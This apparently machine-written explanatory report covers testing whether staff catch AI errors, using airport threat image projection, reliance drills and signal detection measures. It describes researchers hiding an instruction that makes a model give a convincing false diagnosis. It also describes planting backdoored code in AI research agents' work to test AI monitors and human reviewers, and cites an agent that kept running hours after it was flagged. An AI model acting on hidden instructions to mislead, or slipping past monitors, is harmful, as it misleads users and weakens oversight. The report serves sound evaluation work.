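# Periodic testing of staff reliance on automated systems

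## Why people miss errors made by automated systems

Many organisations let an automated system produce a draft, a score or a recommendation, and have a member of staff check it before anyone acts on it. This works only if that person notices when the system is wrong. A reliance test is any exercise that checks whether they do. Usually somebody puts a known error (a planted error) into the system's output and records who catches it. Airports test baggage screeners this way, and companies do something similar when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. In 2024 Hunter and colleagues proposed the reliance drill, a version for people who take advice from AI, in which the organisation deliberately makes the advice worse.

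*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded the kind of miss that these tests are meant to detect. Participants used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself, to produce a function that calculates how much a member of a service owes. The agent's code ignored refunds, so a fully refunded member still appeared to owe the money. The code passed the automatic checks, and a quarter of the people who did this task handed it over with the error still in it. Of the six errors in the experiment, this was the one people caught most often. More than nine in ten let the hardest one through.

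Nobody appears to have published a trial of regular reliance tests on staff who work with AI, so the evidence on whether organisations should run them has to come from airport screening, simulated phishing, radiology and laboratory studies of automation. This section first explains why people miss errors made by automated systems, because testing is worthwhile only if the misses are common and hard to detect by other means.

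### The terms

Suppose a gym uses a tool like the one above to work out its members' monthly balances, and a clerk approves each balance before the invoice goes out.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A clerk might start by opening the payment history behind every balance an automated tool gives her, find that the balances are right, and a few months later open only one in fifty. That may be enough if the tool is wrong once in ten thousand balances, and only by pennies. It is complacency if the tool errs more often or its errors do real harm.

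*Automation bias* means giving automated advice more weight than other available evidence. For example, a member sends a refund receipt, but the tool shows the full amount owing, and the clerk goes with the tool. Unlike the complacent clerk, she has looked at the other evidence.

People who rely on an automated system can make two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a clerk uses a tool that marks doubtful accounts in red, and she approves an unmarked account that contains a double charge. A *commission error* is acting on the system's wrong advice, as when the tool reports that a member is behind on payments and the clerk sends a final demand to someone who has paid.

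*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* depend on what the clerk could have done alone. She over-relies when she accepts a wrong balance that she would have got right with a calculator. She under-relies when she distrusts a correct balance, redoes the sum and enters a wrong one. If she could never have spotted the error, she has still missed it, but she has not over-relied.

### How checking lapses

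Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A clerk who also has to answer the phone and deal with people at the desk may attend to those tasks first because the automated one appears to need no help. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored, glazed-eyed staff who overlook the mistakes of mostly correct models. Her article reports their concern rather than measurements of the problem, and the experiments in the 2010 review apply more to busy staff than to bored staff.

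When errors are rare, neglecting to check feels justified, because each correct balance is a small piece of evidence that the next one will be correct too. One of twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Searchers also tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are trying. An obvious failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, people who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to that second figure, so it is weak evidence of how fast vigilance fades.

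Checking also takes effort every time, but it rarely turns up an error. If the clerk needs five minutes to go through a payment history, and one balance in 200 is wrong, she will spend nearly 17 hours on average for each error she finds, even if she never overlooks one. People openly adjust how much they check. One of the programmers, who felt that the experiment's tasks were low-stakes, said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more."

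However, effort alone is not enough, because a check must be able to expose the error. In the programming experiment, 36 people each did six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 attempts at the tasks with silent defects, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them.

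In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more than the compulsory check, but in 23 of those the extra step was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. To expose the missing refunds, a person had to read the code or try a charge with an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In 35 attempts, people produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They looked at this evidence but missed its meaning in five of those attempts, recognised the defect but failed to repair it in four, and repaired it in the other 26. In two further attempts, people repaired the defect without a targeted test.

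The clerk has the same problem. She can open every payment history and still miss the refunds if it never occurs to her that the tool mishandles them.

Fluent output may also lead people to miss errors. A language model writes wrong answers in the same assured prose as right ones, without the roughness that used to give away poor work. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not follow this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent models worsen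 automation bias but reports finding no study that tested the idea directly, so for trained staff it remains a reasonable suspicion.

### Whether expertise or warnings help

Assigning experienced people and telling them to be careful may not be enough to prevent missed errors. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also appeared in both groups, and training and instructions did not prevent it. It affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. The review covers older kinds of automation, in aviation among other fields, but newer experiments with AI have mostly produced similar results, with some qualifications.

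Experience helps radiologists a good deal but does not solve the problem. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The product was simulated, and its error rate was much higher than a hospital would accept, so these results show how far professionals can defer to a system but not how often they do so at work.

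In one experiment, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. According to the researchers' own paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only six physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Those first answers did not become less accurate over the session, which suggests that the AI's advice caused the decline. Yet in the last block, this group's final answers were 52% correct, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment was small, 38%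 of the participants were still in training, and few real systems deteriorate so abruptly.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger, preregistered, randomised experiment with more than 1,300 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own field, a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong, and a score of five out of ten. The score was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved an eight and others saw work that deserved a two. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. They then asked each teacher for a final mark and measured how many points it was from the correct one.

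When the score of five was too generous, teachers corrected it equally well whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. When it was too harsh, the average gap was 22% wider if they thought an AI had given it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. But when they saw a harsh score attributed to AI, they took its severity as a sign of rigour. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most.

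The 22% compares the two labels and is not the share of teachers who missed the error. A gap of one point under a colleague's name would become 1.22 points under the AI's. The checklist made the right mark unusually easy to work out, and each teacher did the task only once, without months of getting used to a tool. The asymmetry is the finding that carries over best to other settings. A school that tested its staff only with over-generous scores would have found no sign of special deference to the AI.

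Skill at the task seems to help people catch errors more than familiarity with the tool does. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, but the result gives little support to the idea that heavy users of a system learn to notice its errors.

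### What happens as systems improve

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a better system leaves people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every candidate's true score. One group worked without AI. The others got AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and the instructions stated how accurate theirs would be. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted.

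Recruiters with the 85% system followed its recommendation about 74% of the time, and those with the 75% system about 53%. Recruiters spent roughly 19 seconds on each application with the 85% system, 30 seconds with the 75% system, and 20 seconds without any AI. The better system did not noticeably reduce effort below the unaided level and the weaker one raised it, so the phrase "falling asleep" rather overstates what the comparison shows.

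The effect on results is less certain. The HBS AI Institute, in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls it "clear and striking" that recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% one. They made the right decision about 75.4% of the time, against 74.4%, a difference well within chance. On a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, the gap was of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the results on time and effort. He also points out that the better system was right 85% of the time on its own, so its recruiters would have done better by accepting all its recommendations unread. Their overrides lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the experiment that people cite as a warning against over-reliance also shows under-reliance.

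Dell’Acqua's small model of effort holds up better than the accuracy result. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1. After seeing the machine's signal, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability *P*, and can either act on that belief or check the truth, which takes effort equivalent to *C* (less than ½). Checking is worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, a recruiter who is 70% sure will check and one who is 95% sure will not. A more precise machine pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer cases and misses any errors in the rest. Joint accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter checks everything, perfect again with a flawless machine, and lower in between. The result for a useless machine assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Dell’Acqua acknowledges that if people make mistakes when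 they check, joint accuracy is lower when the machine is imprecise.

In this model, people miss errors without being careless. The recruiter skips a check only when the chance of being wrong is too small to justify the effort. Problems arise when the person who would do the check is not the one the error would harm. Checking takes five minutes of the clerk's afternoon, but the false final demand goes to a member she will never meet.

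An organisation that keeps upgrading its systems cannot work out the final error rate from the system's accuracy alone. It also needs the *hit rate*, the share of errors that the person catches. Suppose the gym's old tool got 100 balances in 1,000 wrong and the clerk caught 80, so 20 bad invoices went out. A new tool gets only 40 wrong, but the clerk has relaxed and catches a quarter of them, so 30 go out, more than with the old tool. If the new tool got only 20 wrong, the same relaxed clerk would let 15 through, and the gym would be better off than before. (She may in time also become less able to work out a balance by hand.) Dell'Acqua compared systems with 75% and 85% accuracy, which reveals little about what happens between 99% and 99.9%. But a hit rate measured with last year's tool is a poor guide to this year's.

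### What a record of human review shows

Most organisations do not know their hit rate, meaning the share of system errors that their reviewers catch. They often have only a record that someone reviewed each output, with a name, a time and a ticked box. When an output is correct, a clerk who studied it and a clerk who clicked without reading leave the same record. Nearly all the outputs of a reasonably good system are correct, so even ten thousand of these records are almost no evidence of whether either clerk would notice an error such as a wrong balance.

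Asking reviewers how sure they are adds little. Programmers rated their confidence in 43 of the attempts where they failed to fix a silent defect, and in 34 of those they gave a four or five out of five. Logging how busy reviewers are would not help much either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed the defect left the keyboard idle for 62% of the time, probably because they were reading and thinking, against 43% for those who did not fix it. Typing rate and cursor movement did not separate the two groups. Time on the task was a better sign, at 10.8 minutes for those who fixed the defect and 5.8 for those who did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

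Some reviewers' approvals are also less reliable than others'. *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026) reports research from the university's business school showing that people who check a facial-recognition system's matches vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart. A conscientious reviewer who is poor at this will approve wrong matches in good faith, and the file will show no sign of a mistake.

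To find out how a reviewer responds to wrong outputs, testers need to know which of the outputs the reviewer saw were wrong. They can use real errors that were discovered later, but these are few and exclude any that nobody noticed. Testers can instead insert errors deliberately.

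## How an error is planted and kept from causing harm

Long before anyone worked with AI, psychologists studying watchkeeping thought of planting signals for people to find. Watchkeeping means monitoring a radar screen or a production line for something that rarely appears. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. R. T. Wilkinson published a paper that year on artificial signals as an aid to inspection. Both wrote about improving performance, but an artificial signal can also measure it, because whoever inserts the signal knows where it is and can see whether the watcher responds.

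Airports later made this part of everyday work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reports that in 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began installing X-ray machines that added pictures of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. The agency planned to have 1,200 of them in 454 airports by the end of 2002. Its chief scientific adviser for security said the concept was about ten years old but could not be used until computers were fast enough to run it.

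### How airports plant a threat

The software, called threat image projection (TIP), holds a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs. The American version of 2000 had nearly 2,400 of them. As bags pass through the machine, TIP occasionally merges one of these pictures with the image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the software has to choose a position and an angle for the weapon, match its colour and brightness to the materials that overlap it, and sharpen the edges of the weapon and the bag in the same way. It does not always succeed, and some of the images look artificial.

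A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and a message shows at once whether TIP put it there. If TIP did not, she treats the threat as real. If it did, she needs to look at the bag again without the added image before making a decision about it, because a fictional gun may be covering a real knife. If she misses a projected image, a message tells her so after a set time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). In the FAA's version, a miss also stopped the conveyor belt, and the screener had to search the bag.

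Threat image projection (TIP) is safe mainly because the weapon exists only on the screen. If the screener misses it, nothing dangerous gets on the plane and nobody has to retrieve anything. She also has no reason to ignore a gun that she suspects is a test, since she must press the same button she would press for a real gun to find out.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in early 2020, required TIP to display a message if it tried to project a threat, failed, and left visible traces of the attempt. TIP was not allowed to interfere with the normal working of the X-ray machine or give any sign that a fictional threat was coming. Its messages had to stay on screen until the screener cleared them, without covering the image of the bag. Each screener logged in with a unique identifier, and the system had to be able to store the screener's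 responses for at least 12 months.

Managers can set how often fictional threats appear. *Threat Image Projection*, a page by the manufacturer Rapiscan, lists this among the settings a supervisor can change, along with the time allowed for a decision and the mix of weapons. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and a maximum share of images with a fictional threat, but the European Commission kept the detailed requirements secret so that nobody could use them to get around the checks. The usual rate is probably between 1 and 4% of bags. At 2%, a screener who looks at 1,000 bags sees about 20 fictional threats, although she may never see a real bomb in her career.

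Some airports use ready-made pictures of entire bags with threats inside. Staff can check these for realism beforehand, which they cannot do when the software merges two images on the spot. But Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the method works only where screeners cannot see the luggage itself, because they would otherwise notice that the suitcase on the screen is not the one on the belt. Under the 2015 regulation, the library should also be large enough that no screener sees the same ready-made picture twice within 12 months.

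A screener at an ordinary X-ray machine gets a picture and no advice. TIP therefore tests whether she can find a weapon but, unlike a test of reliance on AI, not whether she will disagree with a machine. The FAA came closer to testing for disagreement when it tried TIP with the CTX 5000, a checked-baggage scanner that raised its own alarms for explosives. Maguire and Dunn explain in their evaluation for the agency that screeners had to learn to tell real threats from innocent bags that set off the alarm. Even there, the dangerous mistake was to dismiss a correct alarm, whereas people who check AI are more often at risk of accepting a wrong answer.

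### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to staff who take advice from AI. A reliance drill, which they compare to simulated phishing, deliberately makes a real AI system less effective to test whether a person over-relies on it. They count a person as over-reliant if she even tries to follow AI advice on a problem she would solve more effectively alone.

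The definitions require only that the person *tries* to follow the advice, so testers can stop her action before it has any effect. Once a doctor presses "send" on a bad email, for example, the testers know she tried to follow the advice and can block the email. The comparison with how well she would do alone is harder to satisfy because a drill does not measure that by itself. Testers have to know it already or assume it.

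The proposal has five steps. Investigators decide how to impair the AI, assess the risk, run the drill, monitor any harm it causes and correct the over-reliance it reveals.

Someone can plant an error by editing the AI's answer by hand, but that takes time, so Hunter and colleagues suggest having a language model put errors into its own answers. They demonstrated this with GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, and a multiple-choice question about a woman with shortness of breath and an unusual heart sound. The correct answer was a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, which the model usually chose. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to give a false answer with a short and convincing explanation, it answered that she had a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible reason.

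This method saves time but gives testers less control over the errors they plant. A model told to make a mistake might make one that any student would spot, one far more dangerous than the tester intended, or none at all. Somebody competent therefore has to read each answer before staff see it, which uses up part of the time saved. Asking for the most convincing explanation possible may also produce errors that are harder to catch than those the system makes in ordinary use.

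Hunter and colleagues illustrate the steps with doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in every thousand, the model would introduce a small medical inaccuracy. At that rate, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would meet a planted error about once every 20 working days. A doctor who tried to send an email containing the error would be marked as potentially over-reliant and told immediately. The hospital could block doctors from sending any email during a drill, and a doctor with an urgent message could suspend the drill.

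If the hospital blocks all email, a doctor who notices that nothing is leaving her outbox may guess why. Letting her send email as usual and holding back only the one with the planted error would be less conspicuous, but the hospital would have to be sure that its software could identify that email every time.

After the drill, investigators check whether the person rejected the bad advice and repair any damage if she did not. Hunter and colleagues also want them to watch for slower effects, such as staff becoming anxious, starting to reject good advice, or switching to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. A person who fails first gets a warning, then a course if she keeps failing. If many people fail, the organisation may need to add safeguards to the work itself or, in the extreme case, stop using the AI.

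Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial, but did not run it, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with deliberately wrong AI advice, followed by feedback. The trial would test whether a drill with brief feedback reduces over-reliance within the hour, and whether it also makes students reject good advice. It would not show how the drill affects a doctor who has used the same tool every day for a year.

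### Choosing the error

The planted error should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that everybody catches it. Hunter and colleagues base the choice on what the organisation wants from the work. If people with enough time would normally get a task exactly right, and a small slip would ruin the result, then a small slip is a fair test. When work has to be quick as well as accurate, a fast answer that is slightly wrong may be more useful than a slow, correct one, and a person who accepts it is not over-reliant. Managers have to decide how bad an error must be to be unacceptable, and plant errors at least that bad. If they cannot decide in advance, they can plant errors of different sizes and see which ones people miss. Missing a minor error is weak evidence of over-reliance compared with missing a glaring one.

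This choice strongly affects the results. In the programming experiment, people missed the hardest error far more often than the missing refunds, so a manager could make the same team look careful or careless by choosing which of the two to plant. Hit rates from different months are comparable only if the errors were about equally hard to spot.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and found that planted letters mainly helped them find real targets that resembled the planted ones. Reading a contract is very different from looking for a T among Ls, but the result is a reason to vary the errors planted. An office that plants only wrong sums may learn nothing about whether its staff would notice a wrong name, and may not make them any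 more likely to notice one.

Omissions are harder to plant than wrong advice. To find out whether someone notices a problem the system failed to flag, testers have to remove a warning it would have given. The case then looks like every other unflagged case, and the person may pass it along without opening it, or never handle it if unflagged cases go through automatically. A safeguard that waits for the person to press "approve" would not work, so testers need to put a hold on the case itself before they remove the warning.

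Testers also have to decide at what stage to plant the error. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents that do research inside the companies that develop AI. One example is a code change with a backdoor, a hidden way into the system. Other AI systems monitor these agents and pass a small share of cases to human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues would count the flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. This count measures the company's overall protection, but a low count could mean that the monitors caught nearly everything and the reviewers saw hardly any flaws. To measure how well the reviewers catch flaws, the company would also have to send some directly to them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of these reviewers.

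Testers can sometimes avoid altering real work. Pistillo and colleagues mention that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. If a laboratory gets one wrong, no patient receives the wrong treatment, because the sample does not belong to anyone in its care. An office can similarly add an invented case to the queue. This protects customers, but an invented case often faces more scrutiny than a blood sample. A careful employee may try to telephone the customer or look up last year's correspondence, and find that neither exists.

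### Live work or a separate test environment

An organisation learns most about everyday behaviour from a drill that comes unannounced during normal work, but a drill is safest in a separate environment where nothing staff do has any effect. Hunter and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between realism and risk, and they would base the choice on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it does serious harm. Investigators should be less confident when staff work under time pressure, when decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and when there are few other safeguards.

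People can easily overestimate how quickly they can stop an automated system. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. A planted flaw could spread during a similar delay if other agents had already begun to build on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI writes and tests, recommends regular exercises that measure how long it takes to halt a system. An organisation should run such an exercise before it plants errors in live work.

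A separate test environment is useful even where live tests are possible. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a 2026 tutorial, argues for testing AI tools for patients' messages in an isolated system, because early experiments inside live medical records could damage data and endanger patients. The tutorial covers testing tools rather than staff, but planting an error in a live record carries the same risks. The disadvantage of a separate environment is that staff know they are being tested, so they expect something to be wrong, and they have no patients waiting.

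An employer running unannounced tests can still tell everyone that planted errors will appear during the year and keep only the dates secret, which is roughly how TIP works. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since people may check more carefully when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

In some jobs the stakes change from hour to hour. A hospital doctor, for example, may go from routine paperwork to an emergency in which a false diagnosis from an AI tool could kill someone. For such jobs, Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager secretly choose a quiet time for the drill, or that staff be able to suspend all drills. Both precautions make the test less representative. If drills happen only at quiet times, managers learn little about how staff behave in busy periods, when complacency is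 more likely.

Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control because they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user there. An officer who believes a false warning may have only minutes to act, and nobody can recall a missile the way a hospital can hold back an email. Even if officers caught the planted error, knowing that some warnings were fake might make them hesitate over a real one. An airport screener can settle that doubt by pressing a button, but a nuclear officer who had to ask whether a warning was a drill would lose time needed to respond.

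For military operators more generally, Hunter and colleagues propose long sessions in a dedicated training environment. The length gives people time to become tired and less attentive, which restores some of the realism of live operations without the risk.

### A worked example: an insurance claims office

Suppose an insurance office has 12 claims handlers, each of whom approves about 40 home insurance claims a day. An AI tool reads the claim and the policy, works out the payment and drafts a letter. When the handler presses "approve", the payment joins a batch that goes to the bank at 6 p.m., and the letter goes out by email. The office decides to plant one error per handler every two weeks, or about one in 400 claims. It appoints a test coordinator who does not handle claims.

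The coordinator reviews claims that the office had to reopen in the past year to see what mistakes the tool actually makes. She finds that it sometimes overlooks the limit on single items, so she picks a current claim for a stolen bicycle worth £2,300. The policy pays at most £1,500 for any item the customer has not listed separately, and the customer bears the first £250, so the right payment is £1,250. She changes the draft to ignore the limit, which raises the payment to £2,050.

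The office also needs some errors that underpay the claimant, such as a draft that deducts the £250 twice and pays £1,000, because claims handlers, like the Greek teachers, might be better at correcting the AI in one direction than in the other.

This step can fail if the coordinator misreads the policy. If the bicycle was listed, the "wrong" draft may be right, and a handler who approves it is marked down for a correct decision. A second person should therefore work out the claim independently. The error can also be unfair if handlers would miss it even without the tool. To check this before using the error, the office could give similar claims to a few handlers without the tool's draft. If most of them also overlook the limit, they need training on the policy, and the test would be a poor measure of whether they rely too much on the tool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes unaided checks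 like this at regular intervals.

Before the coordinator alters the draft, she puts a hold on the claim number in both the payment system and the email system. If she altered the draft first, a quick handler could approve it before the hold was in place. Afterwards, she restores the correct draft before she lifts the hold.

If the handler approves £2,050, a message tells her straight away that the error was planted and shows her the limit in the policy. She then approves the correct draft, which still makes the six o'clock batch, so the customer waits no longer than usual. If she corrects the payment to £1,250, a message congratulates her and the hold comes off. Without that message, she might tell her colleagues that the tool has stopped applying limits, or report a fault to the IT department, which might switch the tool off for everyone.

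A planted error is most likely to escape interception by a route nobody thought of. The handler might phone the customer and promise £2,050. She might go home ill, leaving a colleague to finish the claim by hand in a different system. The tool might copy the wrong figure into the customer's file, where someone might find it a year later. The coordinator should first try the whole procedure on a dummy claim, and should exclude urgent claims, such as those from families with no heating. At five o'clock each day, the coordinator cancels every planted error that is still open.

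Before the test begins, the coordinator needs to write a plan for what to do if the money goes out anyway. She first asks the bank to stop the payment. If it is too late, the office lets the customer keep the extra £800, since the office caused the mistake. If the planted error made the payment too small, the office sends the difference the same day with an apology. Someone then corrects the letter, the customer's file and any statistics that include the wrong figure. The office should also keep the altered draft out of any data it uses to improve the tool, or the tool may learn to repeat the mistake.

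The hold might fail without warning. The five o'clock check would then show the claim as closed, and the coordinator might assume that all was well and not recall the payment. She should therefore compare the amount that reached the bank with the correct amount for every planted claim, including those the handler appeared to catch. If even one wrong payment gets through, the office should stop planting errors in live claims until it knows why.

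For each planted error, the coordinator records the claim number, the error, the correct payment, who saw the draft and when, what that person did, and when she restored the claim. It also helps to note whether the handler opened the policy. The record should include how often handlers rejected correct drafts, since a handler who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Records can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Two handlers may share a login, so the office credits one with an error the other caught. A handler may change the payment to £1,250 because she noticed a different problem, and the software counts the change as a success. Or she may spot the error and set the claim aside to ask a colleague, and the five o'clock cancellation is then recorded as a miss. A short free-text note from the handler would resolve many of these cases.

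**The debrief.** The coordinator talks to the handler the same day, while the handler still remembers what she did. The handler may not have opened the policy, may have opened it and misread the limit, or may not have known there was a limit. Advice to check more often would do little for the last two problems. The coordinator also explains that she planted the error herself and that the tool's drafts are usually right. Hunter and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors, so that they neither ignore the AI nor trust it blindly.

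A handler can still draw the wrong lesson from the debrief. If she has just missed a limit on a bicycle, she may spend the next month checking bicycles. If she describes the test over lunch, 11 other people will check bicycles too, and the coordinator will need a new error for the next round.

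## What a test result can show about a worker or a team

After three months, the coordinator at the insurance office has planted six errors for each of her 12 claims handlers. Two handlers caught all six, eight caught five, one caught four and one caught only two. Her manager wants to know whether the team is catching enough errors, and which handlers rely too much on the tool. She can already give a rough answer about the team from her records, but to judge any one handler she would need far more planted errors and some measurements that the test does not include.

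### Why the hit rate is not enough

A handler who rejects every draft will reject all the faulty ones and so have a hit rate of 100%. The coordinator therefore also needs each handler's false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct drafts the handler rejects.

Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. If the tool is right 98% of the time, so is a handler who approves everything unread. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tests for job applicants who may use an AI system. They call the success rate of someone who submits the AI's answer unchanged the "AI floor". If the floor is *c*, a test needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many questions to measure a person as precisely as a test with no floor. That is three times as many questions for a floor of 50%, and 99 times as many for a floor of 98%. A planted error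 has no floor, because anyone who approves the draft unread gets it wrong.

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one measure of how well a person tells wrong output from right. Suppose every draft gives a handler some feeling that it is wrong. The feeling varies from draft to draft, but it is stronger on average for drafts that really are wrong. She rejects a draft when the feeling passes some threshold. Her sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average feeling for wrong drafts and the average for correct ones, measured in standard deviations:

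*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose Ana catches 80% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of correct ones, while Ben catches 90% and rejects 30%. Ben has the higher hit rate, but Ana is better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones, with a *d′* of about 2.5 (0.84 + 1.64) compared with Ben's 1.8 (1.28 + 0.52). If she rejected 30% of correct drafts, as Ben does, she would catch about 97% of the wrong ones. In a day of 40 drafts, Ben rejects about 12 correct ones and Ana rejects two.

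Ana and Ben also need different advice. Ana could catch more errors just by objecting more readily, while Ben needs to get better at recognising them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy or how often people agree with an AI cannot tell whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence people want before they object.

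The formula breaks down when someone catches everything or nothing, because *z*(100%) and *z*(0%) are infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. To count false alarms, the coordinator also has to know which of the other drafts were correct. A handler who changes a draft may have found a real mistake, so somebody first has to check a sample of unaltered drafts independently.

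### Whether the tool caused the miss

A handler who approves £2,050 for the stolen bicycle has over-relied on the tool only if she would have got the payment right without it.

Researchers disagree on whether a measure of over-reliance should account for what the person thought before seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten took the person's initial view into account. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this stricter approach and counts over-reliance only when someone has the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes her mind. If her first answer already agreed with the AI's, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI.

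In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. An office could ask its handlers to do the same, but they would then have to work out every claim themselves, which defeats the purpose of the tool. Answering first might also change the behaviour the office wants to measure, since the physicians who did so in the heart-sound experiment were less accurate than the others.

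The office could instead give each handler some similar claims without a draft. Suppose a handler gets 17 of 20 right without a draft, but only 12 of 20 when the draft is wrong. The wrong drafts seem to have led her to get five more wrong, but with so few claims, the gap could be due to chance. If all 12 handlers together showed the same gap, it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a fuller test for staff who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. They mainly want to know how much skill staff would retain if the checker failed. The organisation tests the same people with and without the checker, on new cases whose correct answers it has established independently. It then scores the checker alone on the same cases.

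In their model, the squared *d′* values of separate sources of evidence add up. In their example, a simulated organisation's staff reject 5% of correct work. Without the checker, staff catch 50% of errors, so *d′* is 1.645 and its square is 2.71. With the checker, they catch 91.1%, so *d′* is 2.993 and its square is 8.96. The checker therefore adds the difference, 6.25. The checker alone also scores 6.25, so these simulated staff make full use of it. If real staff caught only 80% with the same checker, it would add only about 3.5. They might be deferring to it when they know better, or the checker might detect much the same things as they do.

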